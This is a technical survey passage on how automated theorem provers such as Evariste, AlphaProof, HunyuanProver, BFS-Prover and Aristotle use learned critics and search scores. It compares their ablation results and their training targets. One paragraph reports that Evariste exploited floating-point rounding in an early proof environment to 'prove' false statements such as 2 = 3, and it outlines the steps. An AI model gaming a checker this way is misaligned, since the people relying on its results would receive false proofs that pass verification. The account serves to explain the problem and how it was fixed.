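Evariste searches and trains at the same time, instead of alternating long rounds of each as in expert iteration. Its provers load the latest network every five minutes. Fixed-size queues hold the training examples and drop the oldest, so labels from outdated provers disappear without needing correction.

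On Equations, Lample and colleagues compared making these updates every five minutes, every hour, every six hours and never, and more frequent updates gave better results throughout. On Metamath, a prover without updates levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while one with updates exceeded 74% after seven days. These tests updated the policy and critic together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fresher value estimates.

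### The ablation

To measure the critic's contribution, Lample and colleagues trained Evariste with soft targets, with hard targets and with no critic. For Equations, the table gives the share of 160 mathematical identities that Evariste proved at least once during training. For Metamath, it gives the share of about 1,000 theorems in each set that Evariste proved within eight attempts after training.

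| Test set | Soft targets | No critic | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, identities | 78.1% | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Metamath, validation | 68.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| Metamath, test | 57.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% |

In the runs without a critic, every open leaf had a value of 0.5. The search still tracked which goals it had solved or ruled out, and it still multiplied values, so a partial proof with one open leaf was worth 0.5 and one with three was worth 0.125. Since this baseline already favored partial proofs with fewer open leaves, the gains in the table come from the critic assigning different values to different open goals.

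On Equations, treating every open goal as unprovable did worse than having no critic. Lample and colleagues conclude that setting all these goals to zero is too pessimistic. Some identities need very long proofs because the environment has only elementary rules. Evariste's first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) had 353 steps, and its shortest had 69. Until the prover succeeds, many of the goals on the way to such a proof are still open when the search ends, and a target of zero trains the critic to steer the search away from them. Having no critic means giving every goal a constant 0.5, which doesn't guide the search but doesn't count against these goals either.

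On Metamath, hard targets did better than no critic and equalled soft targets on the test set. This is likely because the policy started out much stronger there. After learning only from human proofs, it proved 61% of the Metamath validation theorems in eight attempts, whereas the corresponding model for Equations never proved more than 36% of the identities, even with far more attempts. The prover would probably later learn to prove a smaller share of the open goals in Metamath, so labelling them 0 did less damage.

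The difference between hard targets and no critic on Equations is also small. The percentages correspond to 101 identities for hard targets, 105 for no critic and 125 for soft targets. Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each version once and give no error bars. Chance could easily explain a difference of four identities, but it less plausibly explains the difference of 20 between soft targets and no critic.

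Some of those 20 may have come from training rather than better guidance during search. The policy and critic share a network, so removing the critic also removed a training task that may have helped the policy. The Equations result also counts everything proved during training, and any extra proofs the critic led to early on would have given the policy more to learn from.

The critic helped, but the training data from which the policy learned tactics made a larger difference. When Lample and colleagues trained the policy on all the proofs they had found of each solved goal, instead of only the shortest, the Equations result fell from 78.1% to 40.6%.

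Evariste's overall results are weaker evidence about the critic, because Evariste differed from earlier provers in many other ways. With 32 attempts per theorem, it proved 72.4% of the Metamath test theorems, compared with GPT-f's 56.2%, but each of its attempts could use 10,000 expansions, about 40 times as many as GPT-f's. It proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems in Lean with 64 attempts, compared with 36.6% for the best model by Polu and colleagues.

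### What the probability refers to

Lample and colleagues multiply the values of subgoals because they interpret a goal's value as the probability that the prover can solve it. But their experiments measured only how many theorems the prover proved, not the critic's calibration or discrimination. The advantage of soft targets shows that they guide this search well, but it is not evidence that the critic is calibrated.

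It is also unclear what event the probability would describe, because solvability depends on the prover and its budget, and both varied. The prover changed every five minutes, and for each training search Evariste randomly drew a budget of 1,000 to 10,000 expansions, the number of tactics per goal, the randomness of the policy's sampling and the exploration constant k. The critic's only input is the goal, so its estimate is at best an average over all these search settings.

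The search can also make its estimates depend on distance. One of the randomly chosen settings is a depth penalty of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. Penalties below 1 reduce values as they move up the tree, so a goal scores lower when its open leaves are far below it. If a penalty of 0.9 applies at each level, a leaf rated 0.8 that lies ten levels down contributes 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.28. Because the soft targets come from these reduced averages, the critic learns a blend of success probability and remaining length, much like the 0.99^d labels of Kaliszyk and colleagues. The four penalties were equally likely, so about three quarters of the searches used one below 1.

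A goal counts as solved when the proof environment accepts its proof, so solved goals are reliably true only if the environment is sound. An early version of Equations compared constants using approximate arithmetic, and Evariste exploited the rounding errors, which allowed it to prove any statement. To prove 2 = 3, it took exponentials of both sides twice, changed the signs and took exponentials again. Both sides were then so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero and accepted the equation. In that environment, a perfectly calibrated critic would have rated every statement close to 1, including the false ones. Lample and colleagues fixed the problem by restricting these comparisons of constants to exact rational arithmetic.

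A sound checker can accept a proof of a statement that differs from the intended problem. Evariste proved a Lean version of problem 6 from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but the formal statement contained a mistake. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, which changed one of the hypotheses and made the problem easier. A high value for that statement would have been justified, but it would not have measured the difficulty of the original problem.

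### Later provers

Meta AI announced that the system had solved ten IMO problems, five times as many as any earlier AI system, and made the model available through a Lean plugin. *Open HTPS*, a Python package on PyPI, is an independent reimplementation. According to its documentation, the available part of the original code does not work. Open HTPS works with any proof assistant and produces training examples for both critics and policies. Its developer expects more search to help but doubts that the exact search algorithm makes much difference to research results.

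The closest successor to HTPS is ABEL, a prover that Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop. Amaury Hayat, one of its four authors, had also worked on HTPS. *ABEL* reports results comparable to the best provers of the time after training on only a few hundred examples. *NanoProof* describes ABEL as an extension of Evariste with incremental improvements and support for Lean 4, the current version of Lean.

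*Aristotle* (2025) describes a related prover that also searches a hypertree of Lean goals with a learned value function. As in Evariste, one model serves as both policy and critic, and a special token selects the task. Unlike Evariste's critic, Aristotle's receives the proof so far and, if one is available, an informal proof, in addition to the current goal. Two identical goals can therefore get different values if only one of them comes with a workable informal proof.

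It remains uncertain whether a critic is worth the extra computation when the policy is very strong. *NanoProof* cites work on BFS-Prover, which found that a large pretrained policy with simple best-first search and no critic can outperform more elaborate tree search. BFS-Prover does not split its goals into separate subgoals, and *NanoProof* leaves open whether the result would hold for provers that do. NanoProof's own prover, which does split goals, proves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each, using about a ninetieth of the computing power that HTPS needed. Following AlphaProof, its critic predicts how deep the remaining proof will be, instead of estimating a probability as Evariste's does.

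## AlphaProof and estimates of the remaining proof length

NanoProof borrowed the idea of predicting the remaining proof's depth from AlphaProof, a Lean prover that Google DeepMind presented in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof's critic estimates this depth in tactics. The system proved three of the six 2024 IMO problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved.

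### Counting the longest branch

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every tactic. The value of a goal is the sum of the rewards from that goal to the end of its proof. If a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, only the lowest subgoal value counts toward the sum. A goal's value is therefore minus the number of tactics on the longest branch of its proof.

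The proof by induction that n + k ≤ m + k has four tactics: `induction k`, one that closes the base case, and two that close the induction step. The theorem's value is −3, which is −1 for `induction k` plus the lower of the two subgoals' values, −1 and −2. The value is −1 for the proof that cites the library theorem.

Hubert and colleagues chose the length of the longest branch over the sum of the subgoals' proof lengths, which they call a natural alternative, because it encourages the prover to split goals into subgoals of similar difficulty. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need ten tactics each, and another leaves subgoals that need one and 15. AlphaProof's target favours the first because its longest branch is ten tactics rather than 15, even though the second leads to a shorter proof overall.

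The network has 3 billion parameters. An encoder processes the goal, and its output feeds a decoder that generates tactics and a value head that predicts the remaining proof length. The value head assigns probabilities to 64 bins and estimates the expected value from that distribution, much as Polu and colleagues' critic averaged over 11 buckets. Hubert and colleagues do not state which lengths the 64 bins cover.

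The value head first learned from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where the number of remaining steps is known. In the main training stage, 90% of each batch came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib, with failed attempts excluded.

In this stage, the policy loss had a weight of 1.0 and the value loss a weight of 0.001, according to the supplementary tables by Hubert and colleagues. With such a small weight, errors in predicted length barely affect the encoder, which learns almost entirely from predicting tactics. This does not necessarily make the length predictions poor, because the value head's own parameters are trained only on the value loss. Hubert and colleagues do not explain why they chose this weight.

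### From a length to a search score

The search needs a number that is higher for better tactics and stays on a fixed scale. If a proof that starts with a given tactic should take n tactics in all, including that one, AlphaProof gives the tactic the score

Q = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

A tactic that finishes the proof at once has n = 1 and a score of 1. The constant is γ in the article, which doesn't give its value. The supplementary tables list a "value discount" β of 0.99, apparently the same constant. The table shows the scores for several lengths and what they would be if the constant were 0.9.

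| Tactics needed | Score with 0.99 | Score with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |

With either constant, a shorter predicted proof scores higher. The choice of constant matters because the search adds an exploration bonus to the score, as HyperTree Proof Search does with its PUCT formula. With 0.99, the scores for predicted proofs of 10 and 50 tactics differ by 0.30, which a moderate bonus can outweigh.

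In HyperTree Proof Search the bonus depends heavily on the policy's probability for each tactic. AlphaProof raises these probabilities to the power 1/200, which makes them almost equal, so 0.5 becomes 0.997 and 0.005 becomes 0.974. The policy still determines which tactics the search considers, because the search samples six from it at each new goal. After that, the choice among them depends mostly on the predicted lengths. Under the published rule, the search first samples six more tactics at a goal after about 2,150 visits.

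For a tactic that the search has not tried, AlphaProof adds a penalty of 32 tactics to the proof length predicted for the current goal. If the predicted length is eight, an untried tactic is treated as needing 40 tactics and scores 0.99³⁹, or 0.68. A tactic that the search has tried, and that still seems to lead to a proof of eight tactics, scores 0.99⁷, or 0.93. If neither estimate changed, the search would choose the tried tactic about 85 times under the published formula before the exploration bonus offset the untried tactic's lower score. HyperTree Proof Search, which uses a default value of 0.5 for untried tactics, often tries every tactic at a goal early on, whereas AlphaProof tends to explore a promising line more deeply first.

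### Choosing among subgoals

When a tactic leaves several subgoals, AlphaProof visits one at a time, whereas HyperTree Proof Search follows them all. AlphaProof replaces Q with 1 − Q in the selection formula, so it prioritizes the unproved subgoal with the longest predicted proof. Starting there can save work on the other subgoals if AlphaProof can't prove this one. Hubert and colleagues describe this subgoal as the one with the largest value, but it has the smallest under their own definition, since values are negative.

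Lample and colleagues had objected that this kind of search may under-explore an impossible subgoal that is wrongly predicted to be easy. AlphaProof reduces this risk by multiplying the exploration bonus by 64 wherever it chooses among subgoals.

Suppose the search has visited two subgoals once each, and their predicted proof lengths are 5 and 30, so that 1 − Q is 0.04 for the first and 0.25 for the second. If the predictions stay the same, the search returns to the easier subgoal after its 11th visit to the harder one. Without the multiplier, it would return only after nearly 200 visits to the harder one.

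The search then passes the lowest subgoal value up to the parent goal, following the longest-branch rule. Hubert and colleagues describe a tactic's value as "aggregated" over visits but do not specify in the article's text whether this means a plain average.

### Why the score is not a probability

A score of 0.91 represents a predicted proof length of ten tactics, not a 91% chance of success. The two would match if each of the nine tactics after the first had an independent 99% chance of working, but training doesn't measure that chance. Changing the constant to 0.9 would lower the score to 0.39 even if the goal, the prover and the predicted length stayed the same.

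The critic learns only from successes, so a better choice of constant would not fix this. For example, if the prover attempts 100 goals that the critic cannot distinguish and proves five, each with four tactics, only those five enter the training data. The critic then predicts a length of four for all 100 goals, which gives a score of 0.99³, or 0.97, although the success rate is 5%. Kaliszyk and colleagues also used powers of 0.99 as labels, but they labeled failures 0, so the average label for these goals would have been about 0.05.

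AlphaProof thus predicts how long a goal's proof will be if the prover finds one. A false goal has no proof to measure, but the network still outputs a number. For example, after `clear h` deletes the hypothesis from the goal n + k ≤ m + k, the goal still looks much like one with a short proof, and the critic could easily predict three more tactics. AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, but a disproof gives the critic a proof length for the negated statement rather than a low value for the original.

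The search can partly correct such a mistake. If the critic still predicts three remaining tactics after the search has applied ten more, the estimated proof length for the false goal becomes 13, and it grows as the search goes deeper. The score falls slowly, to 0.89 at 13 tactics and 0.5 at 70, but another tactic may score higher well before the score drops to 0.5.

AlphaProof still solved 43.7% of 258 past IMO problems with 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips per problem. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues continued training the network on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, which raised the figure to 58.3% and took an average of 500 TPU-days per problem. This training updates the policy and the value head together, so the solve rates measure the whole system's performance and don't isolate the contribution of the length predictions.

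### Three critics in HunyuanProver

*HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence by comparing critics for Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Lean prover.

Their baseline was policy confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in a tactic. Like GPT-f's original priority, it reflects how readily the policy produces a step, and it requires no trained critic.

Li and colleagues trained the second critic to estimate whether the search would succeed from a given state. They labelled each state in a search tree +1 if the search had reached a complete proof from it and −1 otherwise, the numerical equivalents of GPT-f's labels P and N, and trained the critic to minimize squared error. For states with a success rate of p, the best prediction is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so an output of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% probability of success.

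The third critic predicts the number of steps left. Li and colleagues expected an exact number to be hard to learn for complicated states, so they had the critic narrow down a range by repeated halving. For example, if the range is 1 to 8 and 6 steps are left, the critic first chooses 5 to 8, then 5 to 6, and finally 6. The actual range goes up to 64, and any higher number of steps counts as 64.

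To compare two states, the search compares their first choices, then their second, and so on. For consistent paths, this gives the same order as comparing the final numbers, so any advantage must come from making the numbers easier to learn. Nearby distances usually share their first choices, so the critic can learn to recognize distances below about 30 steps before it can tell 11 from 12. The exceptions are distances on either side of a boundary, such as 4 and 5 in the small example, which differ in the first choice.

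In Li and colleagues' sample prompt for HunyuanProver, the critic receives a state with three open goals and predicts how many tactics will finish all of them. It therefore estimates the total number of tactics left, whereas AlphaProof estimates only the number left in the longest branch.

The table shows how many of the 244 miniF2F test problems three successive versions of the prover solved. AlphaProof's search is a type of Monte Carlo tree search, which, unlike best-first search, can return to a state several times.

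| Version | Best-first, policy confidence | Best-first, distance critic | Monte Carlo, success critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 149 (61.07%) | not tested | 152 (62.29%) |
| 14 | 153 (62.70%) | 160 (65.57%) | 162 (66.39%) |
| 16 | 158 (64.75%) | 167 (68.44%) | not tested |

The prover solved seven more problems in version 14 and nine more in version 16 when the distance critic replaced policy confidence. The search method and the policy stayed the same, so these are fair tests of the critic. However, the gains are small, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. The distance critic also helped the prover find more of the long proofs. On some of the easiest theorems, the proofs found with the critic had more steps than those found with policy confidence.

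The comparison does not show whether distance or success is the better target, because Li and colleagues tested the success critic only with Monte Carlo tree search and the distance critic only with best-first search. The difference of two problems in version 14 could come from the critic, the search method or chance.

### Distance as a tie-breaker in LeanProgress

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a distance critic for ReProver, an existing Lean prover, and varied how much influence it had. They ran ReProver on many theorems, kept the shortest proof it found for each, and labelled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. They then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict this number from a state and the tactics used so far.

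Most of the proofs were very short, with an average of 2.47 steps. To keep these from dominating the training, George and colleagues used only 1% of the data from proofs of one to five steps, rising to all of it for proofs of more than 20. This raised the average length to 10.1 steps. The model then has enough long proofs to learn from, but when a state could belong to either a short or a long proof, it will tend to predict a greater length than the original proofs would justify.

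ReProver normally ranks states by log-probability, as GPT-f did before it had a critic. George and colleagues combined this with the predicted number of steps:

score = α × (−2 × predicted steps / maximum steps) + (1 − α) × log-probability

The weight α is 0 for the original search and 1 for a search that ranks states only by predicted steps. With a maximum of 20 steps, the first bracket is −0.5 for a state with five steps left and −1.5 for one with 15 left. At α = 0.2, this difference gives the closer state a 0.2 higher score. The other state can offset it with a log-probability 0.25 higher, which means its tactics are about 28% more probable. A ten-step difference in predicted length therefore has a fairly small effect, and the prediction mainly decides between states that the policy rates about equally.

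| Weight of predicted steps (α) | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The gain of 3.8 percentage points at α = 0.2 is well outside the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The drop at α = 1 is much larger. George and colleagues do not explain it, but it may be because every training state lies on a successful proof, so the model was not trained on dead ends. A search generates many dead ends, and if the model rates some of them as two steps from a proof, a search guided only by the model will keep expanding them. The log-probability helps because improbable sequences of tactics are more likely to lead to dead ends.

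HunyuanProver's distance critic, by contrast, improved the search when used alone to rank states. Its policy and critic were larger, and Li and colleagues made up to 600 attempts per problem, which gave more chances to recover from a bad ranking. George and colleagues ran a single two-minute search and sampled 32 tactics per state. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

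LeanProgress also shows its prediction to people writing proofs in Lean, next to each suggested tactic. "Four steps remaining" is easier for a user to understand than a log-probability.

### Estimating the cost of a solution

The length of a finished proof does not include the failed attempts made during the search. Researchers who write programs to solve board games have instead trained networks to predict how much work the search will take.

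To solve a game, a program must prove that one player can win against every defence. It needs only one good move on the winner's turn but an answer to every move on the opponent's turn, so the search has the same AND/OR structure as theorem proving. A network trained like AlphaZero predicts the chance of winning, which does not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Two moves may both be certain to win, but verifying one could require checking a thousand positions and the other a billion.

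Wu, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*, trained networks to favour quick solutions. They tried two targets, the shortest path to a solution and the estimated work needed to prove it. On problems from Gomoku (five in a row) and Killall-Go, a variant of Go in which White wins by keeping any group of stones alive, the new networks solved more problems than AlphaZero networks.

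*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which the network predicts the logarithm of the number of positions a program must examine to solve a given position. On a base-10 scale, the prediction would be 3 for a position that takes a thousand and 6 for one that takes a million. A central program sends each new position to another computer to solve if the prediction is below a threshold, and breaks the position down further if it is above. A high threshold produces hard jobs that often fail, and a low one produces a great many easy jobs. Predictions that are consistently too low have the same effect as a high threshold.

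Wu and colleagues also retrained the network during the search, on positions that the program had just solved or was about to explore. On 16 Killall-Go openings, this reduced the computing time to 23.54% of what a fixed network needed. They accepted that the network might become less accurate on other positions, because it only had to be accurate where the program was searching. AlphaProof's training on variants of a single problem has a similar purpose. The best solver for 7×7 Killall-Go in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still used the Proof Cost Network.

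The work of proving several subgoals adds up, but AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. In proof-number search, an older method for solving games, the proof number of a position where the opponent moves is the sum of its child positions' proof numbers, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Under this rule, two subgoals that take a thousand positions each count as twice as much work as one, while under AlphaProof's rule two branches of equal length count the same as one.

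*Learning proofs for the classification of nilpotent semigroups* (2021) applies the same kind of estimate to mathematics. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, and it is nilpotent if all sufficiently long products are zero. The proof repeatedly divides the problem into cases, and a neural network predicts the base-10 logarithm of the size of the proof tree after each possible division. If the predictions are exact, always choosing the division with the smallest prediction gives the smallest possible proof.

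That rule works when any choice will eventually lead to a proof. When a choice can fail, a prover also needs an estimate of the chance of success. Suppose one tactic has a 90% chance of leading to a proof and takes 100 expansions to explore, while a second takes 20. Assume that the outcomes are independent and that each becomes clear only after all of that tactic's expansions. Trying the first tactic first takes 100 expansions plus, 10% of the time, another 20, for an average of 102.

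If the second tactic has a 50% chance of success, trying it first takes 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 expansions on average, so the tactic that needs fewer expansions should go first even though it is less likely to work. If its chance is 10%, the average is 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, and the other tactic should go first. Ranking the tactics only by expansions or only by probability gives the wrong order in one of the two cases.

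*Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) combines estimates of win rate and proof size to predict the total computation needed to solve a position. The program outperformed traditional methods on Go and Hex, and produced the first solution of Go on an empty 5×5 board under a common rule against repeating positions.

### Failed goals in Aristotle's training

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. Its critic is trained on failures as well as successes. The positive examples are goals from proofs that the search found, and the negative examples are nearby goals that the search either disproved or could not prove "after significant effort", as *Aristotle* puts it. The critic can therefore assign a low value to a goal like the one left by `clear h`, whereas AlphaProof's training gives its critic no direct reason to do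 so.

The negative examples lie close to successful proofs, so the critic has to learn what separates a good step from a similar bad one. These examples also make the training data unrepresentative of the goals that a search encounters. Even if Aristotle's values were on a scale from 0 to 1, they would not automatically match the share of goals that the prover proves.

Harmonic's account of the search does not specify that scale or give a formula for combining the values of several subgoals. It does compare finding a proof to a minimax problem, in which the lowest subgoal value would set the combined value. Aristotle chooses the tactic with the highest optimistic estimate, then the resulting subgoal with the lowest pessimistic estimate. AlphaProof chooses the subgoal with the largest 1 − Q plus a bonus, which is the same as choosing the smallest Q minus that bonus, so its rule for subgoals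 has the same form. Both provers therefore work first on the subgoal that appears hardest. In AlphaProof this is the subgoal with the longest predicted proof, but in Aristotle it may also be one that resembles goals the prover failed to prove.

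## Ranking goals without estimating a probability

A best-first search uses scores only to rank the open goals, so its critic does not have to estimate a probability or a proof length. Some provers use no critic. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for tree search, can score the same nodes with the policy's log-probabilities, trained reward models, a language model acting as judge, or a reward for novelty.

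### Critics trained on pairs

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, trained a critic for a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover on pairs of proof states, with a label for which state in each pair is better. A proof state here is the whole list of open goals. The critic gives each state s a score V(s), which can be any real number. The training resembles that of the reward models used for chatbots, where the usual loss for a better state a and a worse state b is

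loss = −log σ(V(a) − V(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If V(a) is 2 and V(b) is 1, then σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 also give a loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. A score of 2 on its own could therefore belong to the best state in a search or to the worst. The 0.73 is only the probability that a is better than b, and both may be unlikely to lead to a proof.

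Wu and colleagues collected two kinds of pairs of proof states. The first kind came from successful paths, where they treated the later of any two states as better. The induction proof that n + k ≤ m + k has four tactics and therefore five states, from the theorem to the state with no goals left, which makes ten pairs. They also paired each state on the path with its siblings, the states that other tactics had produced from the same parent without leading to a proof. If the search had also tried `clear h` at the start, the critic would learn to rank the resulting state below the one after `induction k`. Sibling pairs give the critic examples of dead ends, which LeanProgress's training data lacked.

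Both kinds of pairs compare states from the same theorem, so the loss does little to make scores comparable between theorems. The only state that all theorems share is the one with no goals left, and Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the pairs that contained it. Late in training, they nevertheless used the critic to compare theorems, scoring every unproved statement in their collection and continuing to search for proofs of only the top half. Even so, 98.5% of the roughly 21,000 CPU-days they used went to statements that remained unproved.

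The critic correctly ordered 78.0% of 6,510 pairs from the miniF2F test problems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. To test its effect on the search, Wu and colleagues compared best-first search by average log-probability with a mixture in which the critic guided half of the attempts. The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved.

| Attempts per problem | Best-first only | Half best-first, half critic-guided |
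|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

At 256 attempts the mixture solved about 16 more problems. Some of that gain may come from combining two search methods that tend to fail on different problems, rather than from the critic itself, and no run used the critic alone to separate the two effects. Critic-guided search also found longer proofs during training, averaging 4.44 in length compared with 1.66 for best-first search.

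*Compile to Compress* applies pairwise training to a prover that repairs its own failed proofs. Each node in its search tree is a complete failed proof together with Lean's error messages, except the root, which stands for writing a proof from scratch. On a chain of repairs that ends in success, the critic learns to score later attempts above earlier ones. It also learns to score the root above any failed attempt that never led to a success. A failed proof that scores above the root therefore looks more worth repairing than abandoning.

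The prover picks its next node at random, with probability proportional to e^V, where V is the node's score. If the root scores 1 and two failed proofs score 2 and 0, their chances of being picked are 24%, 67% and 9%, respectively. Adding a constant to all three scores changes neither these chances nor the training loss. Doubling the scores keeps their order but changes the chances to 12%, 87% and 2%, so this search depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

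With 64 attempts per problem, the larger prover solved 124 of 360 olympiad problems when the critic chose which nodes to search, and 109 when nodes were picked uniformly at random. On the 244 miniF2F test problems, it solved 212 with the critic and 206 without. On PutnamBench, both searches solved 63 problems with 64 attempts, while with 256 attempts the critic's search solved 110 and the random search 104. Learning to repair proofs mattered much more than choosing which to repair, since the original prover had solved only 32 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts.

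### Ranking by the policy's own probabilities

BFS-Prover, a Lean prover from ByteDance, has no critic. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, score a state by the log-probabilities of the tactics that lead to it:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Here L is the number of tactics between the theorem and the state, p₁ to p_L are the probabilities the policy gave those tactics, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives GPT-f's original priority, which penalizes every further step. The priority becomes the average log-probability when α = 1, which does not penalize depth alone. The table compares a state one tactic from the theorem with a state four tactics away.

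| State | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tactic with probability 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Four tactics with probability 0.6 each | −2.04 | −1.02 | −0.51 |

The search expands the shallow state first when α is 0 and the deep one first when α is 0.5 or 1.

Xin, Xi and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the critic. Games have definite wins and losses, but a proof attempt can continue indefinitely without either, which makes partial progress hard to judge. They also calculate that a critic doubles the number of model calls. The running time grows by less than that, because scoring a state takes one pass through a network, while writing a tactic takes one pass per token. In *Compile to Compress*, where the prover writes whole proofs, the critic took less than 0.1% of the running time.

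BFS-Prover instead uses failures to train its policy. At each state on a successful path, Xin, Xi and colleagues paired the tactic that worked with one that Lean had rejected, and trained the policy to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. The loss has the same form as a pairwise critic's, but the negative examples cover a narrower range than those in sibling pairs because they include only tactics that cause errors. Lean accepts `clear h`, for example, so that tactic would never appear among them. This training raised the miniF2F result slightly, from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048 attempts.

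Xin, Xi and colleagues compared BFS-Prover with two provers that use critics. The third column gives the maximum number of tactics sampled per problem.

| Prover | Critic | Tactics | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Yes, in half of the attempts | 4.9 million | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | Yes | 1.9 million | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | No | 2.5 million | 70.8% |

Pooling the proofs from searches with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 raised BFS-Prover's score to 72.95%. These results show that a prover can be competitive without a critic, though a critic might still have helped. The three provers had different policies and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a critic, and the paper gives no results for BFS-Prover with one added.

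Critics improve results in experiments that hold the policy fixed. Li and colleagues improved HunyuanProver by replacing log-probability with a distance critic, and Lample and colleagues found that HyperTree Proof Search did worse without its critic. In *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, Sadi (2026) added a small value head to InternLM2.5-StepProver to prune unpromising branches. This raised the share of 1,000 library theorems proved from 45.7% to 51.9% with one attempt per theorem.

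BFS-Prover's results cast doubt on one argument for critics. Wu and colleagues had built their critic because log-probability search seldom found long proofs. Xin, Xi and colleagues kept α at 0 throughout training, the setting that most favours short proofs, yet the average proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in a sample from an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. A better policy gives each correct tactic a higher probability, so the penalty for depth shrinks.

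### Rewarding novelty

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 also searches without a critic. It writes a whole proof, keeps the part before the first error, and adds the tactics in that part to a search tree. It then selects a node in the tree and continues the proof from there.

The only result that Lean can reward is a complete proof, and the search stops as soon as it finds one. Until then every reward is zero and gives the search nothing to go on. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, therefore give a reward of 1 whenever a continuation adds at least one new node to the tree, and 0 otherwise. At state s, the search chooses the branch a with the highest

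score(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a) + √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

W and N are totals of rewards and visits, as in HyperTree Proof Search. In both totals, each new visit to a branch multiplies the weight of its earlier visits by 0.99, so a result from 100 visits ago counts about 0.37 times as much as the latest. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, and without this discount a branch could keep a high score from its early discoveries. The discount is unrelated to proof length, unlike AlphaProof's constant of 0.99.

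The ratio W/N is roughly the share of recent visits that produced something new. It does not measure progress towards a proof, so a branch below a false goal keeps a high score as long as the policy can rearrange that goal in new ways.

With 16 runs of 6,400 samples each, independent sampling of whole proofs solved 60.2% of the miniF2F test problems. Tree search solved 61.1% without novelty rewards, 60.7% with the rewards but no discount, and 62.7% with both the rewards and the discount. The full method solved six more problems than independent sampling and four more than tree search without the rewards. The gain is small, and Xin, Ren and colleagues do not present novelty as a replacement for a critic. They write that exploiting promising lines, using what a search has learned, "remains unexplored", and they propose training a critic to prune incomplete proofs.

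### Two theoretical accounts

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, ask how accurate learned scores must be for a prover to succeed. Their prover scores the candidate tactics at each state, applies the highest-scoring one and never backtracks. The correct score for a tactic is the chance that the best possible prover would finish within the remaining budget after applying it. Lean's response to a tactic is deterministic, so this chance is 1 if a short enough proof exists from there and 0 if not.

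They assume that the training data covers the states the prover will reach, that the candidates always include one of the best tactics, and that similar states have similar correct scores. They also assume that the training labels are right on average about the best possible prover. If no score is then wrong by more than ε, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most

2 × ε × the average number of tactics tried per theorem

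With an error of 0.01 and an average of 20 tactics, the shortfall is at most 40 percentage points. With an error of 0.03, the formula gives 120 points, which is no guarantee. Shorter proofs tighten the bound because the prover has fewer chances to go wrong.

The bound depends on how accurate the scores are, but inaccurate scores do harm only when they lead the prover to choose the wrong tactic. Sonoda and colleagues show that the bound improves if near-ties between the best and second-best tactics are rare, since small errors can only reverse close comparisons. A simpler conclusion follows from their model, in which the correct scores are all 0 or 1. If every error is below 0.5, every tactic that keeps a proof within reach scores above 0.5 and every other tactic scores below it. The prover then always chooses a good tactic when there is one, so the shortfall is zero even if the scores are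 inaccurate.

This supports the case for ordering, but the condition has to hold at every state the prover reaches, and a single wrong choice can end the attempt. A best-first search can return to a tactic it passed over, so a wrong choice may only slow it down. The assumption about labels is idealized, as Sonoda and colleagues acknowledge, because real labels come from provers that fail on many provable goals.

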